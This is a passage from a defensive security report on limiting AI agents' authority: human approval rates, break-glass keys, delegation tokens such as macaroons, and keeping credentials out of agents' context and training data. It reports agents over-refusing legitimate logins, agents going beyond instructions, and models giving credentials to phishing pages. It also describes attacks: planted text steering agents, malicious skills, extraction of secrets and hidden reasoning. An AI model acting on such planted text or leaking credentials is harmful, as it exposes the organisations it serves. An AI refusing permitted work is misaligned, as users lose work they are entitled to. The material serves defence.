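Several of these defenses rely on a person to review a request and refuse it. The evidence that people do this is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous ones by hiring 1,053 testers and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

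The testers worked on a practice project where they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic reviewer that it sells. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

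Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving whatever is inside that file. The harness should use the request's fields to write a description for the duty officer, such as "disconnects server 417, takes supply records offline, reversible from the controller". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that future AI systems may manipulate poorly informed people into granting more permissions, which would be easier for an agent that writes its own requests.

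Batching combines related actions into one request. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about the approach rather than security, but they suggest that people read plans. A batch must list every machine, because an intruder could otherwise hide one extra server among twenty.

Risk tiers save the officer's attention for the decisions that need it. On the base they might look like this:

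| Action by the agent | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read a machine's status | The rules, without asking anyone |
| Isolate a supply or office server | The duty officer, once per incident |
| Isolate a server that many units share | Two people |
| Isolate the command post | Nobody can grant it |

Suppose the agent handles 200 alerts in a night and makes three calls for each, to read the status, isolate the machine and confirm the result. Asking the officer to approve every call would take 600 requests. Asking only about isolation would take 200, and grouping the alerts into 20 incidents would reduce that to 20, well below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. But even at their freshest, the testers caught only about 17%, so the staff should set the ceiling as if the officer will approve everything.

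A second AI model can also review requests. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so the agent can't argue its case to the reviewer and text planted in the output can't reach it directly. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%, mostly because it mistook vague instructions for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

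### Breaking the glass

At 02:10 the intruder floods the issuer, and the procedure stops with server 417 still connected. Staff have prepared an emergency route for this situation, called break-glass access after the glass in front of a fire alarm. The duty officer opens a safe, which sets off an alarm in another office, and takes out a sealed hardware key that the controller accepts without contacting the issuer. The officer isolates the server by hand, and the controller records every action. The next morning, staff replace the key and ask the officer to explain its use.

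The key in the safe is standing access, since it has to work when nothing else does. The safe, the alarm and a review the next morning protect it. Parkinson and colleagues describe a 2010 scheme that gave employees a regular allowance for exceptional access, deducted more for riskier requests and punished people who exceeded the allowance. They propose a refilling budget for agents, which nobody has tested, with deductions that grow as an agent asks repeatedly or comes closer to a forbidden combination. They also point out that agents don't fear audits, so software has to enforce the budget.

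For the same reason, only a person should be able to break the glass. An attacker can easily fake an emergency with planted text, and an agent that acted on it would have nothing to lose when questioned afterward. Agents also shouldn't use the emergency route to make up for missing permissions. At Noyan's rate of 21%, a night with 200 alerts would produce 42 tasks with missing permissions, and people learn to ignore an alarm that rings 42 times a night. Those cases should go to the duty officer as ordinary requests.

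An intruder who knows about the safe might flood the issuer so that the staff take out the key. The staff can limit the damage by making a key that can only isolate machines, not reconnect them or change their settings. They might also exclude the command post from that key and keep a second key for isolating it, which takes two people to use.

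## Delegating to another agent without widening its authority

At 02:05 the duty officer expands the agent's authority. Besides isolating server 417, it may now read the server's logs and change the base firewall's rules, both through the network controller. The logs are long, so the agent hands them to a second agent, the log reader. The log reader will read every line the intruder planted, so it should be able only to read server 417's logs. It especially must not be able to change the firewall, because one new rule could let the intruder back in.

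The easiest way to share access is to copy the token, but that would give the log reader access to the firewall too. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares copying a token to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. You can't cancel the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. PAL codes have the same weaknesses, and a crew can't turn a group code into a code for a single weapon.

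The agent could also ask the issuer for a second, narrower token, but the intruder floods the issuer at 02:10. It would be better if the agent's harness could narrow the token without contacting the issuer.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose authority any holder can narrow. The token relies on a keyed hash, H(k, m), which turns a key k and a message m into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but recovering the key from the string is impractical.

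The controller makes up a secret root key K and a public identifier, id, and hashes each restriction under the previous result:

```
s0 = H(K,  id)
s1 = H(s0, "action is read_log_417 or change_firewall")
s2 = H(s1, "time is before 02:30")
```

The agent's harness receives the identifier, the two restrictions and the last result, s2, which serves as the signature. It never receives K, s0 or s1. To make a token for the log reader, it adds two restrictions:

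```
s3 = H(s2, "action is read_log_417")
s4 = H(s3, "time is before 02:15")
```

The log reader's harness gets the identifier, all four restrictions and s4. When the harness makes a request, the controller uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s4. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

Suppose the log reader tries to regain permission to change the firewall. If it deletes the third restriction, it needs a new signature, H(s2, "time is before 02:15"), which it can't compute without s2. It can add a restriction such as "action is change_firewall", because it can use s4 to compute the next signature. But the controller requires all the restrictions to hold, and no action is both `read_log_417` and `change_firewall`, so the new token permits nothing.

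Headquarters needs a similar one-way step to derive the code for one weapon from a master code, but a macaroon lets every holder take that step. The protection fails if the first agent's harness leaks s2, for example by writing its own token into a log that the log reader then analyzes.

A restriction can also require proof from a third party, such as confirmation from the duty officer's desk that an incident is still open. To add this restriction, the harness generates a random key r and encrypts it twice, once under the current signature and once for the desk, together with the condition to check. The desk decrypts its copy, confirms that the incident is open and returns a second, short-lived macaroon signed with a chain that starts from r. The controller recomputes the signature, decrypts the other copy of r and checks the desk's proof without contacting the desk.

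*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies the idea to groups of AI agents. It translates the user's request into a token's permissions, then narrows the token offline at each delegation. The hashes guarantee only that later agents can't add permissions. If the translation grants too many permissions, the first token is too broad, and the tokens derived from it may be too.

### Letting other services check the token

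Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can also forge tokens. If the controller and the firewall both checked the same macaroons, a break-in at either would let the intruder make tokens for both.

Biscuit, an open-source token format, avoids this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block containing permissions and a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder creates another key pair, signs a new block containing restrictions and the new public key with the old private key, and then destroys the old private key. Any service can check the chain using only the issuer's public key. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks.

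Macaroons used to have a speed advantage. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for a keyed hash, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 to generate an RSA key pair. But AgentCap, which uses a newer signature method, takes a median of about 151 microseconds for a three-level delegation chain. An AI model usually takes far longer to write its next tool call, so speed seems a poor reason to choose macaroons for agents.

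### Exchanging a token at the issuer

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, standardized the route through the issuer. The agent's harness sends the issuer its own token, a second token that identifies the log reader, and the access it wants. The issuer applies its policy and returns a new token, which might contain:

```
sub:    duty-officer-7        (whose authority)
aud:    network-controller
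scope:  read_log
exp:    1796091300            (02:15)
act:    log-reader            (who is acting now)
   act: incident-agent        (who acted before)
```

The gateway in front of the controller can use the same exchange to trade the agent's token for one of its own.

Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. A delegation token identifies both the officer and, in its `act` field, the agent acting for the officer. An impersonation token omits that field, so the controller's log would show the officer reading the files. The base should require delegation because investigators will want to know which agent did what.

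The `act` field only records the chain. The standard tells services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, and it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. An issuer with a careless policy could therefore return a token for the firewall along with an accurate record of the chain. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would have each actor sign proof of its own step. That makes the history harder to fake, but the draft leaves it to others to decide what each actor may do.

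| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the narrower token | The holder | The holder | The issuer |
| Can the holder narrow it while the issuer is down? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can check it | The service that made it | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the issuer's public key, if the token is signed |
| Can the chain grow broader? | No | No | Only the issuer's policy prevents it |

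For the base at 02:10, a token that the harness itself can narrow is the better choice. Token exchange suits an organization that already uses OAuth and wants to record every delegation in one place. An organization can also combine the two, since an OAuth issuer can deliver a Biscuit as its token.

### AgentCap's rule for a child grant

AgentCap writes its rule for delegation as a comparison between a parent token and its child. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept the child only if

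- a′ = a and r′ = r (the same action and resource)
- b′ ≤ b (no more calls)
- e′ ≤ e (no later expiry)
- d′ < d (fewer further delegations allowed)

where the primed letters belong to the child. Suppose the agent has a token to read server 417's logs, good for 20 calls until 02:30, with d = 2. It can give the log reader 10 calls until 02:15 with d = 1. The log reader can pass on up to 10 calls with d = 0, and the chain ends there. The firewall permission is in a separate token, which the agent keeps.

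The gateway checks the chain from the newest token back to the one the policy engine issued. At each step it verifies the signature, compares the token with a record of its parent's limits and checks whether anyone has cancelled the grant. A separate policy determines which types of agent may delegate to which.

The rule requires the resource to stay the same, so an agent with a token for every server's logs can't pass on access to only server 417's logs. It first has to request a narrower token from the policy engine. If the token were a macaroon, the agent could add the restriction itself.

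If a child may receive narrower resources than its parent, the system has to decide what counts as narrower. That depends on the subject matter, as Subramanian and Sengupta note. A program can check that 10 calls are fewer than 20, but it can't determine whether "diagnose the firewall" is narrower than "maintain the firewall" unless someone has defined both. Muruaga's system avoids the comparison by intersecting the parent's permissions with those of the child's role. If the parent may use {read_log, change_firewall} and the role of log reader allows {read_log, search_log}, the child gets {read_log}. The child also inherits all of its parent's prohibitions and adds its own.

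The base should leave none of this to the model. Ordinary code in the harness can assign a fixed role to each kind of subtask, so that planted text can't cause the first agent to request a log reader with broader permissions.

### Cancelling the parent grant

Suppose the duty officer cancels the first agent's access at 02:10, five minutes before the log reader's token expires. What happens to the log reader depends on the design:

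| Design | When the log reader loses access |
|---|---|
| AgentCap | At its next call, because the gateway checks every step for cancellation |
| Macaroon, if the controller deletes the root key | At its next call, along with every other token made from that key |
| Macaroon that needs fresh proof from the desk | When its last proof expires, perhaps at 02:11 |
| Exchanged OAuth token, checked locally | At 02:15 |

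The last row follows from the standard, which treats an exchange as a single event that doesn't tie the new token to the old one. Cancelling the old token therefore needn't affect the new one. The standard leaves each installation to decide whether the issuer passes the cancellation on. Where the issuer doesn't, a short lifetime is the main protection, and the sample token in the standard lasts one minute.

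Subramanian and Sengupta want cancelling a grant to also cancel every grant made from it, so that a user has an emergency stop. In their example, a person gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000, and Atlas gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it. If the user cancels Atlas's grant, an airline that follows the chain of grants back sees the cancellation and refuses the booking. They concede that this is extremely hard, or even impossible, if the airline checks tokens entirely offline.

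Cascading revocation can also cut off too much access. If the log reader works on two incidents, closing one shouldn't stop its work on the other. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of authority remains. On the base, giving the log reader a separate token for each incident would have the same effect.

Cancelling a grant doesn't undo earlier actions. The log reader keeps whatever it has read, and a firewall change that the controller has already accepted may still go through. Zhou and Zhang point out that if a request timed out, cancelling the grant prevents a retry but doesn't reveal whether the original request succeeded, so someone has to query the controller to find out.

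### Proxies

Setting d = 0 in AgentCap stops the log reader from creating another token, but the log reader can still tell other agents what it has read. Capability theorists already knew about this proxy problem.

Bucci and colleagues go further and call bans on redelegation counterproductive, because an agent that can't delegate will share its credential or relay requests, and the records will no longer show who was responsible. Their argument seems right for reading logs, where an accurate record is more useful than a ban that agents can get around. A limit on delegation depth is still useful for keeping a confused agent from creating hundreds of helpers.

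The first agent is the more dangerous proxy on the base because it still has the firewall token and may follow bad advice in the log reader's report. The gateway has to treat that report as untrusted text, as AgentCap does when it rejects a sensitive value that appears only in such text.

### Small grants that add up

AgentCap's rule compares each child only with its own parent. Suppose an agent has a token to isolate office servers, good for five calls, with d = 2. It gives four helpers five calls each, and each of them does the same for four more. Every grant obeys the rule, but unless the gateway also keeps a common count, together they allow

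5 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 105 isolations.

Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping a shared count. Before an agent acts, the system checks what remains of the task's total and reserves part of it for that agent in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both take the last unit. A retry has to reuse the original request's identifier. If nobody knows whether a request succeeded, its share stays reserved.

Agents can also combine permissions of different kinds. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on Android phones, where two apps can pool their permissions to do what neither could do alone. On the base, the log reader might be able to see supply records and another agent might be allowed to email a contractor, so together they could leak the records even though neither could alone.

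Muruaga's system keeps a session history, shared by every agent in the chain, and a list of forbidden combinations. For example, once any agent has read confidential data, the system blocks messages to the outside. To test this without relying on a model to fall for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. The system cut the success rate of data-stealing attacks on AgentDojo's four domains from between 75% and 100% to zero. It also substantially reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

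The guarantee holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the system decides on requests one at a time. It also covers only a single session, so if the log reader and the mail agent work in separate sessions, neither session's history contains the whole leak. The basic threat model assumes that the attacker controls just one agent, which is optimistic when several agents read the same planted log.

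Another approach is to inspect the combined result before anyone uses it. In *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), this review cut the rate at which prohibited uses went through from 86.0% to zero, with no loss of authorized ones. These were controlled experiments, so the reviewer may do worse on material not designed for the test.

### A valid chain for the wrong task

If a planted instruction leads the first agent to have the log reader examine the command post's logs, and the first agent's token happens to cover them, every signature will be valid and every grant narrower than the last. The chain shows that the officer's authority passed through the first agent to the log reader, but not that the officer wanted anyone to read those logs.

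Muruaga adds a separate check against a statement of the task. The person who starts the session writes the statement in advance, listing the resources and actions the task involves and any that are off limits. The check reduced successful destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and attacks that manipulated data from 90.5% to 12.1%. It can still miss a harmful action of the same kind as the task. For example, if the officer's statement includes changing the firewall, a bad firewall rule still fits it.

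### NATO's custodians

NATO's nuclear arrangements let commanders delegate a mission without handing over the weapon. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual describes two lines of authority. NATO commanders give an allied unit its mission, and American commanders separately authorize the American custodians to release the weapon. Even in wartime, the custodians hand it over only after a valid order has arrived through both lines. An allied commander can therefore pass the mission to a squadron, and the squadron can pass it to a pilot, without giving either of them the weapon.

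In a software chain, agents pass along the access itself. If the log reader gives a bearer token to a third agent, that agent can use it at once, with no guard between them. The network controller is the only party present at every use, so it has to act as the custodian.

A macaroon's third-party restriction can provide the second line of authority. The controller would issue the firewall permission on the condition that the duty officer's desk confirms each change. The agents pass the token to the controller, but the desk's proof comes from the officer and names the exact rule to add. An agent deceived by the intruder can still request a bad rule, and a tired officer may approve it, but no agent in the chain can give that approval.

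Once the custodians release a bomb, the pilot has it, but the controller makes each firewall change itself and can refuse the next one. Log data is more like the bomb, because the controller can't take back a file it has already sent.

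## Keeping credentials out of an agent's context, logs, memory and training data

The controller can't take back a log file after sending it, and if the file contains a password, the password is gone too. Suppose the base hasn't yet moved the administrator's password for the network controller into the gateway, and the agent still has it. Copies could then spread without any attack:

1. The staff type the password into the agent's settings file.
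2. The agent runs a diagnostic command that lists the running programs, and the output shows the password that one of them started with.
3. The harness adds this output to the model's context window, the text that the model reads at each step.
4. The harness saves a transcript of the session for troubleshooting.
5. The agent writes a note in its long-term memory about how to log in to the controller.
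6. The agent sends the log reader a message with the same instructions.
7. The agent writes a script for isolating servers, includes the password, and publishes the script in a repository that contractors can read.
8. A company collects the repository as training text for a new model.

If an outside company runs the model, the password leaves the base at step 3. Every copy works on all 2,000 machines.

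### Settings files

Setup guides for MCP servers often tell people to put a key in a configuration file. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, reports finding 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirming that 2,117 of them worked. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. Private code is probably worse, since the company found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones.

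In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software that spread through shared code packages, stole credentials and posted them on GitHub. GitGuardian analyzed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about 42 copies per machine and nine per secret. Automated build servers made up 59% of the machines.

### What the model reads

People often paste secrets into the conversation themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real coding conversations with AI models for keys and passwords. The search flagged 209 conversations, and manual inspection confirmed real secrets in 111 of them, including some keys that still worked. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of those 111.

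Tools also expose credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. The team searched a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of one marketplace, for signs of credential handling. They then ran 3,156 suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials, and three researchers reviewed the 1,427 that did something questionable.

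The researchers found that 520 skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 maliciously. In the careless group, 1,007 of 1,371 faults (73.5%) were printed debugging messages. Printing a token on your own screen used to be fairly harmless, but agent frameworks copy printed output into the context window. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that renews it. The 3.1% is probably an undercount, because the researchers dropped any skill without a familiar keyword and stopped each test after two minutes.

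One of the malicious skills, bybit-trading, secretly ran a program that showed a fake password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys. The marketplace's maintainers banned its publisher, but the code kept spreading through other people's copies.

Once a credential is in the context window, only the model's judgment prevents the agent from sending it to a stranger. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested this with phishing, meaning fake messages and login pages. When the user had told the agent to log in somewhere, models gave credentials away in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. Without such an instruction, leaks were rarer, but agents refused legitimate logins much more often. Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, leaked credentials in 31.2% of cases with the instruction and 1.8% without it, while its rate of wrong refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

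### Transcripts, memory and messages

A transcript can contain secrets that the person sharing it can't see, because some AI companies return the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, examined this hidden reasoning in 6,708 publicly posted agent sessions and found sensitive information in 4.9% of them. The finds from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. Often the user had asked the agent to clean up the session before sharing it, and the model had listed the secrets to remove in its encrypted reasoning. The technique for reading this reasoning stopped working after the researchers told the companies about it.

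There is less evidence on long-term memory, and direct counts of secrets in agents' memories are hard to find. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 704 private details from the genuine sessions, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Those 64 may have come from the agent's memory, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text. Memory deserves more attention because a note about the controller's password can return to the context window in every later session, where an attacker can try to extract it with newly planted text.

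Agents also post secrets where other agents can read them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. The scan only matched patterns, so some of the strings may have been placeholders or made up. One agent produced nearly a third of the 25,376 suspicious strings of all kinds, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves.

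### Published code

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets leaked in public GitHub code in 2025, which it says is 34% more than in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) quotes a 2024 count of 23.8 million from GitGuardian's previous report, which would make the increase about 20%. GitGuardian may have revised its older count. Its announcement of the new report (GitGuardian, 2026) also said that leaked secrets were growing faster than software, but published code changes rose 43% that year, so even with a 34% increase in secrets, the number per change fell slightly.

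Secrets appeared in 3.2% of changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. GitGuardian cautions against simply blaming the tool, because people decide what to publish. Projects that use an agent may also connect to more outside services and so have more keys to leak. Chen and colleagues found credentials written directly into the files of 107 skills. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI help, but AI probably also helped write many of the skills without hardcoded credentials.

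### Training text

Joe Leon of Truffle Security, another scanning company, searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, counted a secret only if it worked when used to log in to its service. The scan found 11,908 such secrets on 2.76 million of the 2.67 billion pages searched. The title overstates the finding a little, since Leon searched the public archive and not DeepSeek's own files.

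A model can't necessarily repeat a secret from its training text. It is more likely to if the secret appears there more than once, and 63% of the secrets Leon found were on more than one page. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 5.3 million Python files used for training and found sensitive data, including email addresses as well as keys, in about 18% of them. Two small models had memorized the sensitive parts of about 7% of the files, which the paper defines as reproducing them better than code the models had never seen.

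Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, fine-tuned three small models on 100 keys from each of five services. Given ordinary prompts, the models reproduced an average of 28 to 44 of every 100 keys, with a range of 3 to 59 for individual services. The keys were easy to memorize because each training set was tiny. Zhao and colleagues also got three deployed models, Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce keys that matched ones on public GitHub, but didn't test whether the keys worked. A thief could have found those keys on GitHub anyway, so the leak from the model matters most after the owner has deleted the public copy.

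### A broker that holds the password

A credential broker is a service that holds secrets and makes calls for the agent. If the base's gateway keeps the administrator's password, it can act as the broker. The agent asks the gateway to isolate server 417, and the gateway adds the password after the request has left the agent. Only the controller's answer comes back to the agent, so the eight steps have no password to copy.

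Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the sandbox that Corvic's agents use and made 16 checks, all of which the broker passed. The code logged in to GitHub without ever having the key. They found no key in the program's settings, in the usual files, in the request as the code saw it or in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. This is a decent sign that the broker works as designed, but they didn't test redirected requests or a hostile destination, both of which a determined attacker would try.

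A connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics, failed because Corvic's broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't do its job. On the base, the same mistake would leave server 417 connected, so the staff should test every connection before they need it.

A broker stops the agent from reading the password but not from misusing the connection. If the gateway accepted every command, planted text could still lead the agent to disconnect the command post, so the gateway needs its list of two permitted combinations of machine and action. Kenney and colleagues scored the danger of overly broad connections at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one. These scores are their own judgments, but the small drop makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce what it can do. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the user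 approves a standardized description of one operation, and the service that holds the credential carries out only that operation.

Brokers have other weaknesses:

- They gather many secrets in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, detected unauthorized access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the intruder took or used every secret.
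- The controller sees every request as coming from the broker, so the broker has to record which agent asked.
- The service at the other end may repeat the credential in an error message. The broker therefore has to check replies before passing them back.

### Handles for secrets inside other text

When an agent writes something that needs a secret, such as a script that posts to a chat channel, it can write a handle in the secret's place. *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026), published on the blog of a product called Kody, describes how Kody does this. The agent's code contains only a name, such as "slackBot", and Kody substitutes the real key as the request leaves for the network.

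Planted text could tell the agent to send the handle to an attacker's server, and a poorly designed system would replace the handle with the real key. Kody prevents this by filling in a key only for websites that a person has approved for that key, and the agent can't change that list. By default, Kody also puts keys only in a request's header, the part that normally carries logins, because a key in the web address could end up in a server's logs and one in the body of a message could be published on an approved site. A handle still doesn't limit what the agent does with an approved service. Dodds notes that a Slack token can post to any channel its bot has joined.

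Handles can also confuse the model. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) compared ways of hiding file paths, keys and other private details from the company that runs the model. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks each. The table shows the range across the models.

| What the model saw | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5–100% |
| Generic labels, such as "API_KEY" | 2.5% |
| Labels with a type and number | 20.5–38.5% |
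| SlotGuard's substitutes | 89.5–100% |

SlotGuard replaces a key with a fake one in the same format and shortens file paths while keeping the file type. When a local tool needs the real value, SlotGuard restores it outside the model's view. Generic labels in place of keys and paths failed because models use the form of a path or key to work out the next command, and some models took a label to mean that the key was missing. Designers of handles should therefore test whether the agent can still do its work.

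### Redaction before storage

Redaction software searches text for secrets and removes them before the harness saves the text or sends it on. It helps with secrets that no broker holds, such as a password that a user pastes into a request, but only if it recognizes them. Xia and Park describe a key that turned up in the output of a command that listed running programs, as in step 2. The key was inside a longer expression, so software that searched only for patterns like "api_key=" would have missed it.

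In Xia and Park's tests, typed labels alone let through 23.5% of 852 planted credentials, mostly because some were split up or buried in other text. SlotGuard also tracks later appearances of a secret it has already seen, and it let none through. The planted credentials were synthetic, and Xia and Park don't claim that SlotGuard can find every secret.

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of copies and a password sits in nine places, the average in the Shai-Hulud data. If the scanner's misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

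1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

If the scanner misses a password only because of its format, it has a 5% chance of missing all nine copies and otherwise catches them all. The true figure probably lies between these, because the surrounding text also affects what a scanner detects.

Scanners also flag harmless text. Of the 209 conversations that the software flagged for *WildCode Revisited*, 98 contained no real secret. Removing a harmless string from a saved transcript does little damage, but removing a machine's ID from the agent's working text could stop the agent from isolating server 417. The base could therefore redact saved transcripts aggressively and working text more cautiously. No scanner can redact encrypted reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues advise removing encrypted reasoning blocks from a transcript before publishing it.

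### Why cancelling works better than deleting

Deleting a leaked secret can leave copies of it elsewhere. After Chen and colleagues reported the 107 skills with credentials in their files, developers fixed 91.6% of those cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository that don't update when the original changes. Backups create the same problem. Many organizations keep backups that nobody can alter, so that an intruder can't destroy them, and restoring one brings the password back.

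Secrets are even harder to remove from model weights, because they aren't stored in one place. Retraining without the secret would work but is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to make it forget specific data. Chu and colleagues' method, CodeEraser, pushes a model away from the secret while preserving the code around it. On one model with 7 billion parameters, it cut their measures of memorization by 93.89% on average for groups of 32 samples, and the model's coding scores barely changed. It took about 47 seconds per sample.

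To use CodeEraser, the owner has to know exactly which secret leaked. It also changes only one copy of the model, so anyone who downloaded the weights earlier still has the old version. A model that passes a test of forgetting may also still leak the information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then applied four unlearning methods, several of which scored well on the standard test. When another model reworded the questions, the supposedly forgotten facts leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of answers, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning.

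Gupta and colleagues used a fairly low threshold for counting an answer as a leak. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the automated judge on only seven. Partial recall also matters less for keys than for biographies, because a key with one wrong character is useless. So the figures may overstate the danger for keys. Even so, nobody should rely on unlearning to protect a password that still works.

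Cancelling the credential makes every copy useless. One key in Leon's data appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains, and its issuer could disable all of those copies in one step. Rekeying a PAL similarly makes the old code useless, even if people who heard it still remember it.

In practice, owners often don't cancel leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. At that rate, half of those still working in 2026 would still work about eight years later. Leon gave up on contacting some 12,000 website owners, many of whom wouldn't have known what a secret key was, and went to the companies that had issued the keys. Those companies cancelled or replaced several thousand.

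Automatic cancellation goes further. When a scanner finds a credential in public, it tells the issuer, which disables the credential at once. Someone has to know who owns it and which jobs depend on it, and a later section covers how to keep such records. The method also has gaps:

- A thief may find the credential before the scanner does and needs only seconds to use it.
- Many secrets come with no safe way to check whether they work. GitGuardian says that companies which act only on confirmed secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.
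- Cancelling an encryption key doesn't protect old files. Anyone with the key and a copy of the files can still read them.
- An intruder can trigger a cancellation on purpose. If the intruder posts the gateway's password publicly at 02:10, software that cancels it immediately could keep the base from isolating server 417.

The base could handle each credential differently. Software can cancel the agent's 30-minute token as soon as a copy turns up, because the issuer can replace it in seconds. For the administrator's password, the gateway should keep a second account ready so that it can switch before the first one stops working.

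## Making a copied credential useless to a thief

Cancelling a leaked token may come too late, so it would be safer if a thief's copy never worked. A stolen PAL code is useless without access to the weapon, but a bearer token copied at 02:04 works from any computer that can reach the network controller.

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' other systems, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. The table adds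 the experience of one victim, the network company Cloudflare (2025).

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 | The thief uses the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 | The thief reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 | The thief first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 | The thief exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
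| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26 | Google publishes its warning |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organizations. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention the token theft.

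The export from Cloudflare took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. The thief had also taken refresh tokens, which can renew expired access tokens. Before the export, the thief looked up how many requests Salesforce allowed, and Cloudflare thinks this was meant to avoid detection.

The thief was mainly after more credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw the thief search the stolen data for cloud access keys, passwords and database tokens. Cloudflare searched the support cases stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into them. It replaced all the tokens and found no sign of misuse.

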